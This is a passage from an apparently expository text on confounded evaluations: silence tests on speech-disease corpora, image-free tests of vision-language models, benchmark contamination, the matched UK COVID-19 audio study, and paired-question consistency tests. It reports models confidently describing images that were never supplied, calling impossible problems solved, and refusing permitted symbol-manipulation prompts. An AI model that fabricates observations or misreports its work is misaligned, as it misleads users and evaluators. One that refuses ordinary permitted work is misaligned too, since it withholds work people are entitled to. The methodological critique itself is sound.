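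Even the 63.1% accuracy is probably no evidence that the classifier can detect Alzheimer's. The study used one recording per person from a dataset of 168 patients and 99 healthy people. A program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time.

The result shows that the background noise in the Pitt corpus is enough to identify the patients. By itself, it doesn't show that a classifier trained on full recordings relies on that noise, because such a classifier might use the speech, the noise, or both. The classifier trained on silence had only the noise to learn from.

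Liu and colleagues have better evidence on this point from another experiment. They trained a classifier only on the speech of patients and healthy participants, then tested it on the interviewer's voice without retraining it. It still identified 83.1% of the participants correctly. The interviewers did not have Alzheimer's disease, so the classifier must have learned something from the participants' recordings that was also present when the interviewer spoke, most likely the effect of the room or the equipment. Interviewers may also talk differently to people with dementia, but in the same experiment in Mandarin, the classifier identified only 64.1% of participants correctly.

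Removing noise from the full recordings lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 82%. On the Mandarin recordings, accuracy only went from 81% to 80.7%, so the filter had not simply damaged the speech. The corrected 82% is close to what other groups report for cleaned-up versions of the Pitt recordings, and it is well above 63%. This also suggests that the recordings contain some real information about the disease in the speech, along with a large shortcut.

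### Five more speech collections

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a silence test on five other collections to see whether they had the same problem. They extracted three kinds of features from the sound, trained a standard classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest. They measured performance with weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size. The ranges below cover the three kinds of features.

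| Collection and task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's | 112 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 37 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

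Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full recordings. The numbers fit that description, but several of them are weak evidence.

TORGO looks the most like Pitt, but it has only 15 speakers, seven of whom have dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. A test set with a fifth of the speakers would have three people. Each made many recordings, but one person's recordings resemble each other, so the test set is closer to three cases than to hundreds. A classifier that gave each speaker a random label would get all three right one time in eight.

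The depression corpus has enough people, but only 66 of its 275 participants are depressed. A program that always answers "not depressed" is right for 76% of them. Its F1 is 2 × 0.76 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.86 for that class and zero for the depressed class, so its weighted F1 is 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. For one set of features, the classifier using full recordings scored 0.66 and the one using silence scored 0.67. Neither score is evidence that the classifier learned anything, so their similarity is not evidence of a shortcut. The best result from silence, 0.74, is more interesting, but it is only modestly above 0.66.

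In MDVR-KCL, classifiers given only silence scored much lower than those given full recordings, for all three kinds of features. After noise removal, silence still scored lower for two kinds, but for the third it scored 0.87 against 0.73 for the full audio. The test set had only seven or eight people, so I would not read much into that exception, or into any single figure for this collection.

Neurovoz is the most useful of the five. Its 112 speakers are split almost evenly between people with and without Parkinson's disease, and according to its protocol, all were recorded in the same room conditions with the same equipment. Yet classifiers given only silence scored almost as well as those given full recordings. After noise removal, scores on silence fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing, while scores on full recordings stayed between 0.68 and 0.74. So the background contained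 a cue that was enough for a good score, but a classifier with access to the speech did about as well without it.

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording took place instead of a diagnosis. They scored up to 0.89 using silence alone. This confirms that background sound can identify a site, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut in any study that records patients at one site and healthy people at another. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge they have not shown that confounders explain all of the performance. Their results are a good reason to run the silence test routinely, but the evidence from each of the five collections is weaker than the evidence from Pitt.

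### Image questions without the images

Many frontier models accept images, and developers test them with benchmark questions about pictures, charts or medical scans. The equivalent of the silence test is to ask the same questions without the images.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy and tended not to mention that the images were missing. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images attached, the models tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number when asked for the number on a licence plate.

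The 70–80% overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy while learning nothing from the text. MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, has five options per question, so the expected score from guessing is 20%. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers that to 57%, which is still a lot.

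The models also differed more than the average suggests. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than it scored from text alone. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that text contributed more than images for every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro may have used the images better or declined more often to answer without them.

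The most quoted result comes from a much smaller model, a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

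The comparison with radiologists is unfair because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But the small model can't process images, so its score must come from patterns in the questions and answer options. The held-out questions have the same patterns, just as a random test set preserves the link between infection and a hospital's tablet. This is strong evidence against using ReXVQA scores to measure how well a model reads X-rays, but weaker evidence about how the frontier models got their scores, because they may never have learned those patterns.

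Asadi and colleagues also found that the wording of the test affects scores. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories under this instruction than when the image was removed without telling it. The researchers suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as though there were an image, but they did not examine its internal workings. Designers who rely on the "best guess" instruction will miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

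Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models and three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions. Random guessing alone would cause much of that loss, since if three models guessed among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The deletion also leaves behind questions whose most plausible answer is wrong. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues sensibly advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used to clean them.

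### Questions that should need the image

A reasonable objection to these tests is that some questions include enough text to answer them properly. Doctors can often make a diagnosis from a written case history, and a model can legitimately do the same. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of removing images differed greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal.

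The Microsoft Research team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many had little more text than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Guessing would get about 35 of the 175 right, and GPT-5 got 66, far too many to be luck. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

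Gu and colleagues then traced part of the cue to the answer options by replacing the wrong options, one at a time, with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily to exactly 20% when all four wrong options were new. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. So the answers given without the image depended on the original combination of options. The models may have learned which diagnosis tends to be correct among a set of similar ones, or they may have recognized the list from a question in their training data. Either explanation fits the results of this experiment.

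GPT-5 might use the options when it has nothing else and the image when it has one, so subtracting the columns does not show that 37.7 of its 66.3 points came from shortcuts. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point formally, arguing that an answer given with an image does not show whether it depended on the image, so comparing it with the answer given without one is only a proxy.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to testing reliance. For 40 questions, they kept the text and swapped the image for one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign of shallow associations between images and answers, but the image must have determined many of GPT-5's answers. If GPT-5 had ignored the image, it would have repeated its old answers, 83.3% of which were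 the original correct option, and so been right on at most 16.7% of the altered questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may also be due to the new images being harder to read.

Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies. Later work has mostly measured how often models describe images that aren't there, rather than how many answers they get right. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates of 57.3–75.0% among 14 models on 19,004 samples. They then added a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question before releasing the answer. Its best versions cut the rate to 5.9–7.2%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that further training cut the rate in ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models stopped describing blank images, and their remaining errors came from real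 images of the right kind that belonged to another question. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid.

Such training is good for users, but it makes the missing-image test less informative. A model that declines to answer without an image will score near zero, as GPT-4o did, even if it relies heavily on the answer options whenever an image is present. Swapping images avoids these refusals because the model still receives an image of the right kind.

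### Test questions added to the training data

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that models had memorised some of the solutions, but it did not show how much this raised their scores. Researchers can measure the increase by contaminating a model themselves, much as Han and colleagues added biases to their own data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included the 5,000 test problems and solutions from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. They varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had learned only to recite solutions.

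Recitation was also fragile because language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and one wrong word can derail a memorised solution. Increasing the randomness cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated ones. The drop was largest for long solutions.

The largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without memorising the answers. The measurement is clean because nearly every correct answer was memorised. But this also limits what we can infer about frontier models, which can solve many problems they have not seen.

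Experiments on larger models found smaller gains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model and compared further training on 15,000 clean examples with training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but the score on another competition didn't change. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave an average of 61.2%, higher than the contaminated model's. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on benchmark test sets, also reports smaller gains than expected. Models with widely different real ability can therefore score high on a contaminated benchmark.

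Evaluators who can't see the training data can measure the gap between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its accuracy on reworded ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this method on existing results from versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had contaminated in known ways. Training on the test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 percentage points. For two models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the gap was −1.2 points.

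The method needs a clean model for comparison because rewording can make the questions harder. On one of the four benchmarks, even uncontaminated models lost about 21 points. The method also fails if the model has trained on reworded questions, although comparing its scores on reworded and newly written questions revealed a gap of 33.4 points.

Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models, none of them recent. Switching to reworded questions hardly changed the ranking, and no model moved more than three places. They attribute this to contamination affecting the models to a similar degree. If so, the benchmarks still gave a fair ranking of the models. But contamination that raises every score equally makes every capability claim based on those scores too generous.

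Rewording also misses the gains a model makes from training on questions that are equivalent to test questions but phrased quite differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), models trained on such equivalents improved on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that merely covered similar topics had no such effect. At realistic levels of contamination, the equivalents could raise scores on unseen questions at least as much as exact copies did. Keeping some of a benchmark's questions private therefore doesn't fully protect it, because a model can become good at that benchmark's kind of question without becoming much better at the subject.

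This can happen by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its developers had unknowingly trained on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. GPQA's publishers distribute all of its questions under the default label "train", so the developers' software treated them as training data. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that phase of training and would have investigated a sudden jump in any of them, but the scores rose gradually, as they would have if the model had been learning science. Outsiders found the questions after the release by reading the published training data.

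## Matched comparisons and the UK study of 67,842 people

Researchers can also leave the recordings unchanged and choose more carefully which people to compare. A matched test set balances infected and uninfected people on the measured confounders, so detecting one of those confounders doesn't improve a classifier's score. Coppock and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, using the largest collection of PCR-checked recordings made for the purpose until then.

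### Two ways into the study

The UK Health Security Agency set up the study in early 2021 to check independently whether software could detect COVID-19 by sound. Volunteers answered questions about their health on a web page and made four recordings on their own phone, tablet or computer: one cough, three coughs, three sharp breaths out, and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Recruitment ran from March 2021 to March 2022. After quality checks removed 5,157 records, the study had 67,842 participants, of whom 23,514 were infected.

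The labels were much more reliable than in most earlier datasets. Every participant had recently taken a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, and the researchers linked each recording to the official result instead of asking participants to report it. They also discarded results from laboratories under investigation for errors.

The volunteers came from two programmes. NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people because they had symptoms. REACT was a survey that tested random samples of people in England to estimate how common the infection was. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the numbers for participants up to November 2021:

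| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT | 164 | 22,857 |

About 99% of the infected participants came through Test and Trace, and 96% of the uninfected came through the other programme. This was unintended, and arose partly because the study at first contacted Test and Trace users only after a positive result. People who had symptoms but tested negative were also much less likely to take part than those who tested positive.

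The two programmes brought in people who sound different, even though a recording doesn't capture which programme invited them. About 97% of the infected participants reported symptoms, compared with 23% of the uninfected, and the median age of the infected was 12 years lower.

### How enrolment inflates a link

Recruitment bias is a link between the label and other traits that arises from how participants were enrolled. Coppock and colleagues explain it with a causal diagram. In the diagram, COVID-19 infection causes symptoms, and infection, symptoms, age and gender all affect enrolment. The dataset contains only people who enrolled, and selecting people by a common effect links its causes to each other or strengthens an existing link.

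To see the size of the effect, suppose that 2% of the people in a town of 10,000 are infected, and that 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected have symptoms. Coppock and colleagues use these rates to illustrate the general population. A study then enrols 299 of the townspeople, in the same proportions as the real study.

| | Infected, symptoms | Infected, no symptoms | Uninfected, symptoms | Uninfected, no symptoms |
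|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 130 | 70 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Enrolled | 100 | 4 | 52 | 143 |

In the town, a program that predicts infection only from whether someone has symptoms has an AUC of (1 + 0.65 − 0.20) / 2, or about 0.73. Among the people who enrolled, 96% of the infected and 27% of the uninfected have symptoms, so the same program has an AUC of about 0.85. The disease is the same in both groups, but the study enrolled 77% of the infected people with symptoms and only 6% of the infected people without them.

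Coppock and colleagues also express the change as a correlation, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one. It rises from 0.15 in the general population to 0.66 among the enrolled. This exaggerates the bias, because correlation also depends on the share of people who are infected. If the imaginary study had enrolled the same numbers of infected and uninfected people without regard to symptoms, the correlation would still have been about 0.45. The AUC doesn't depend on that share, so its rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is the fairer measure.

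Enrolment can also create a correlation between a symptom and COVID-19 that doesn't exist in the population. For example, if 20% of people have a symptom unrelated to COVID-19, and infected people with the symptom are five times as likely to enrol as infected people without it, 56% of the infected participants will have it. If the uninfected participants come from a random survey, 20% of them will have it. A program that detects the symptom will then have an AUC of 0.68 for detecting COVID-19.

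### Building the matched test set

The team fixed its analysis plan in advance, including who would be in each training and test set. This was sensible because three kinds of classifier, four kinds of recording and nine combinations of training and test data gave 108 results for each measure of performance. Researchers who choose their main result after seeing that many can usually find one that makes their classifier look good.

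To build the matched test set, the researchers sorted people into groups whose members all had the same:

- recruitment programme,
- ten-year age band,
- gender,
- yes-or-no answers on cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all.

Within each group, the researchers kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people and dropped the rest. This reduced the test pool from 3,820 infected and 7,301 uninfected people to 907 of each.

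In the hypothetical study, only 52 uninfected people have symptoms, so matching keeps 52 of the 100 infected people with symptoms. It also keeps the four infected people without symptoms and four of the 143 uninfected people without symptoms. Each group now has 52 people with symptoms and four without, so predicting infection from symptoms alone gives an AUC of exactly 0.50.

The real matched set had nearly the same mix. In it, 93% of people had symptoms, so it mostly compares people ill with COVID-19 to people ill with something else. Only about 63 of the infected people in it had no symptoms, which makes it a weak test of the MIT team's claim to detect infection in people who feel well.

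### The scores after matching

The simplest of the three classifiers was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes using the 6,373 standard sound measurements. The second was a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The third was a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. It had already learned general features of sound from more than two million clips.

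| AUC | Sentence, random split | Sentence, matched | Three coughs, random split | Three coughs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Bayesian network | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Transformer | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

In the headline result, the transformer's score on the spoken sentence fell from 0.846 to 0.619, with an uncertainty range of 0.594 to 0.644. That is still better than guessing, but the classifier ranks only about 62 in 100 pairs correctly. Scores were lower for coughs, which had drawn most of the excitement, than for speech.

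Matching accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.23 fall. A single trained network scored 0.800 on the whole test pool and 0.619 on the matched people in it. The network that scored 0.846 had trained on more than twice as many people, so comparing its score with 0.619 overstates the effect of matching.

The network scored 0.800 on a test pool that Pigoli and colleagues had designed to be hard. They filled it with groups that were missing or rare in the training data, including speakers of certain first languages, members of certain ethnic groups, and infected older people. The network also scored 0.818 on volunteers who joined after November 2021. But in both test sets, infected people were still more likely to have symptoms, so a classifier that was detecting symptoms could still score well. Matching the later volunteers lowered the network's score on them to 0.621.

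A network might also fail to learn a faint trace of the virus because symptoms are so much easier to learn. To check, Coppock and colleagues retrained the transformer on matched people, 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected. Its AUC was 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the matched later volunteers, which was no real improvement. I find this less decisive than it first appears, because the training set was only a fifth of the original size and the team didn't match it on recruitment programme. Doing so would hardly have been possible, because the designers had deliberately moved REACT's infected people and Test and Trace's uninfected people into the test pool. The network could therefore still learn any audible difference between the two programmes.

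The researchers plotted the original network's internal representations of the recordings, with similar ones close together. In the full test pool, infected people formed clusters, but the same clusters also separated people with a cough from people without one. In the matched set, the recordings still clustered by cough but no longer by infection. The plot is open to interpretation, but it is what one would expect if the network had learned to detect coughing illnesses in general.

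The classifier also did not obviously work well for any particular group. In 84 of the 88 largest matched groups, the result was compatible with an AUC of 0.62. But some of these groups had as few as ten infected people, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences between them.

### The 2026 reanalysis

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data with newer audio networks in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*. They found that recruitment programme alone predicted infection with an AUC of 0.997 in the training data and 0.50 in the matched test set. The training figure is higher than the 0.97 calculated from the participant table above because the people who broke the pattern were in the test pool. The result shows how much a classifier could have gained from cues to recruitment, but He and colleagues caution that it does not show that any audio classifier used them.

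They then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of three networks that had already learned from large collections of sound, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. On the matched test set, the AUCs were 0.538, 0.542 and 0.577. The network with the highest score was not independent of the study's data, because its earlier training had included the study's own training recordings. The scores are lower than the 0.619 reported by Coppock and colleagues, but they had adjusted their whole network to the task, so the difference isn't evidence that the signal is weaker than they thought.

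The reanalysis mainly tested a popular training method that teaches a network to link each recording to a profile of the participant's age, sex and symptoms. Developers hope that this also teaches the network about disease. He and colleagues compared training on correct profiles with training on profiles from another participant who had the same diagnosis and sex. Correct profiles made the networks slightly better at finding the right profile for a recording. They changed the AUC for detecting infection in matched people by between −0.03 and +1.30 points (on a scale of 100), and all the uncertainty ranges included zero. The same was true on three other collections, including one for tuberculosis. The ranges are wide enough to allow a modest benefit, but there is no sign that learning more about the person improves the diagnosis.

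### Symptoms as part of the signal

The most serious objection to the UK result is that COVID-19 causes symptoms, so matching people on symptoms blocks the causal path from infection through symptoms to sound. If the software detects a cough caused by the virus, it has detected an effect of the virus. A thermometer would also seem to be a poor test for flu if researchers compared only people with the same temperature.

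The objection is right that 0.619 measures something narrow, which is how well the classifier can use sound to distinguish infected from uninfected people of similar age who report the same symptoms. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform in the general population, where infected people do have more symptoms than others. The 0.846 doesn't measure that either, because the people enrolled weren't representative of that population.

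Coppock and colleagues argue that this is the question that matters, because a signal is useful only if people can't report it just as well themselves. People know whether they have a cough, and asking them is cheaper and more direct than recording them. In the same study, a questionnaire did slightly better than the audio classifier in a simulated general population. Software that merely detects coughing could still be worth having for some uses, such as monitoring people passively or screening people who have a reason to lie about their symptoms.

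The objection is also weaker than it seems, because matching removes only the differences that the questionnaire recorded. Two people who both tick "cough" can still cough differently. If COVID-19 gave coughs a distinctive sound, as the early papers suggested, the matched test set would have preserved it, and a good classifier should have scored far above 0.62. Matching removed the advantage of detecting who had a cough at all. The objection applies even less to the claim about people without symptoms, since they have no symptoms to match on, but the study had too few of them to settle that claim.

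Part of the 0.846 score probably reflects real effects of the disease, exaggerated by the way people enrolled. But the claim that software can detect illness from audio is much weaker than the claim that it can tell COVID-19 from other illnesses, which is what the headlines were about.

### What is left in the 0.62

Matching can only balance measured variables, so the remaining 0.12 above chance could come from a weak effect of the virus or from unmeasured confounders. Coppock and colleagues tried two exploratory methods to find out which.

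The first uses a deliberately weak classifier. The researchers reduced each recording to a few numbers that capture the main differences among uninfected people's recordings. The classifier was so limited that it could barely tell coughing from laughing, so they reasoned that anything it got right about COVID-19 must come from a crude confounder. When they removed the people it had classified correctly, the transformer's UAR on the rest fell from 0.59 to 0.51. But removing the people one classifier gets right will lower the score of any other classifier that responds to similar features, whether those features are confounders or real effects of the virus. As the researchers removed more people, the score fell below 0.50, whereas a classifier with no signal to use would score about 0.50.

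The second method replaces each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. All the recordings now come from uninfected people, so nothing in them can be caused by COVID-19. If the classifier had been detecting something unique to the virus, its AUC should have dropped to 0.50, but the support vector machine's AUC dropped from 0.60 to only 0.55. Coppock and colleagues take this as a sign of some unmeasured confounding. Another possible explanation is that COVID-19 causes the same hoarseness as a cold, which the replacement recordings could also contain. They describe the results of both methods as inconclusive, and I agree.

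Pigoli and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' recorded details alone, without sound. It scored 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on an earlier version of the matched test set, with 984 people on each side. The support vector machine, using only sound, scored 0.60 on the same people. The 0.59 must come from details that the matching left unbalanced. The survey asked about symptoms such as fever, fatigue, headache and loss of smell, which were not among the matching variables. A tired or feverish person may well sound different, so unmatched symptoms could explain much of the audio classifiers' remaining performance after matching.

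The matching did not control for two other differences. Participants recorded themselves after receiving their test results, so those who knew they were infected may have spoken differently, the problem Akman and colleagues raised about fear in the voice. Participants were also not matched by recording date. Test and Trace users with negative results could not join at the start, so they probably recorded later on average than infected participants, in a different season and with different viruses circulating. A similar gap in dates caused problems in the ComParE data.

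These remaining confounders would mostly raise the score, so they don't support the earlier papers' high claims. Because of them, 0.62 is better read as a rough upper limit on how well these classifiers detected the virus itself than as an estimate of it. The study can't rule out that a better classifier would detect more. It also tested newly trained classifiers, not the ones from the earlier papers.

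Matching after the fact also discarded three-quarters of the infected people in the test pool. Pigoli and colleagues suggest that future studies watch for such imbalances during recruitment and make an extra effort to enrol underrepresented groups, in this case people with symptoms who tested negative.

### Paired questions for language models

Evaluators can ask a language model the same question in two forms, whereas medical researchers cannot record the same person on the same day with and without COVID-19. The UK study kept symptoms the same and let infection vary. Paired questions usually do the opposite, keeping the required skill the same and varying details that should not matter. If a model gets one version right and the other wrong, either it depends on one of those details or its answers are partly random.

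*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four questions each, all easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and may have different correct answers. Each model answered every question six times.

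The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right across four tries at each of the four versions. On this score the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. The five models' average error rate was about 3%. If those errors had fallen at random, only about 60% of families would have passed all 16 tries. If each model had instead either mastered a skill or lacked it, it would have failed every try in some families and none in the rest, and the strict score would have stayed near 97%. The actual score of 86% is in between because the errors were concentrated on particular versions of a question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of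 the four versions.

Models from different companies often failed on the same version. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which they got wrong in 78 of 108 tries. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A benchmark that included only one of the four could have made the models look either good or bad at that skill, depending on which one it used.

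Not all of this is evidence of shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to misperceiving an image. Only 8% looked like a shortcut in the usual sense, where the tested model gave the answer to a familiar version of the question, such as the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. People also tried only the original question in each family, so a variant that 15 models get wrong may simply be harder, for people as well.

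The questions are also atypical, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model on a panel had failed. The 86% is therefore a poor measure of reliability on everyday requests. The questions are "easy" only in a relative sense, since individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original ones right. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 tries.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment. Each puzzle describes a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The paired version reverses the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. The line is unchanged, so the correct answer must stay the same.

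GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, but on 33% of the pairs it got exactly one version right. The changes in the two directions almost cancelled out, so comparing the averages alone would suggest that wording made no difference. If its answers to the two versions had been unrelated, about 41% of the pairs would have split this way, so the model was only a little more consistent than that. Some of the inconsistency is probably randomness that would also appear if the same wording were repeated.

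Changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" revealed a more systematic problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 71%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, improved from 81% to 86%. A ranking of the two models would have depended on which pair of words the test designer chose.

More reasoning removed most of these inconsistencies. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got both versions right or both wrong in 79% of pairs. At high reasoning effort, this rose to 99.4% for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, accuracy was 94% on one version and 65% on the other, but Jiang and Zhai also changed the presentation in that test, so length may not be the only cause. These models are older than the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, and developers can clearly reduce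 sensitivity to wording.

An objection similar to the one about symptoms applies here, because somebody has to decide which details should not matter. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents mathematics problems in scrambled formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked back and forth horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was identical, but the vertical text was arguably harder to read. Averaged over all the formats, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its drop is poor evidence that it could not do the mathematics.

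Paired questions also have an equivalent of the unmeasured confounder, a shortcut that works on both versions. Jiang and Zhai point out one in their puzzles. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, so a single statement that mentions one of them is enough to answer it. A model could be perfectly consistent without working out the order of the line.

One remedy is to change something that should affect the answer and check that the answer changes. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable engineering problems with flawed versions that a model should reject. The paper reports that models can notice that a problem is impossible and still call it solved. The samples are small, and a gap between two versions of Claude Opus did not replicate when the researchers repeated the test with up to 30 pairs per model.

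## Tests on other datasets, devices and newly written tasks

Matching balances the measured confounders, but all the recordings still come from one collection. Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out data from the collection it trained on. External validation uses data that another group collected elsewhere, where the sick and the healthy probably didn't use the same phones in the same rooms as in the first collection. A classifier that relied on such details should do worse on the new data. A frontier model's training data may include every public benchmark, so the nearest equivalent to external validation is a test written after the model's training ended, or one from a new source.

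### Tuberculosis coughs from three collections

Early studies of tuberculosis coughs reported AUCs of around 0.95, almost always from small private datasets and internal validation. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, used three public collections to find out whether such scores survive a move:

- CODA has phone recordings from seven countries. The researchers trained on Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania, where each country had used a single phone model.
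- TBscreen comes from Nairobi. It has spontaneous coughs and coughs that people produced on request, with three devices recording at once.
- The Zambian collection has requested coughs, with four devices recording at once.

They trained classifiers on one collection, chose the best settings there, and ran the result on the others without further adjustment. The older approach, with hand-picked sound measurements or ready-made audio features and simple classifiers, reached an AUC of 0.71 at best within a collection. Deep networks did slightly better:

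| Trained on | AUC in the same collection | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 0.76 | 0.74 (TBscreen, requested), 0.63 (TBscreen, spontaneous), 0.58 (CODA) |
| TBscreen, spontaneous | 0.73 | below 0.60 |
| CODA | 0.64 | below 0.60 |

For the older approach, the choice of classifier mattered less than the choice of collections. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their internal scores are slightly inflated because they picked the settings that gave the best ones. Part of each drop from those scores therefore doesn't reflect a real loss of performance.

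The apparent success, 0.74, depends on very few people. No device in TBscreen recorded more than 38 people coughing on request, and all but five or six of them had tuberculosis. With so few people to rank the patients against, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way, so the published range of 0.67 to 0.80 is probably too narrow. If the result is real, the type of cough may explain it, since the Zambian participants also coughed on request. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had already found in *TBscreen* that their classifier for spontaneous coughs did not work on requested ones.

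### Predicting the country

In the CODA data, each of the three countries had a different phone model and tuberculosis rate (16% of participants in Tanzania, 40% in Vietnam and 48% in Madagascar). Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the best design from a competition held on this dataset, trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative coughs, and averaged its predictions by country.

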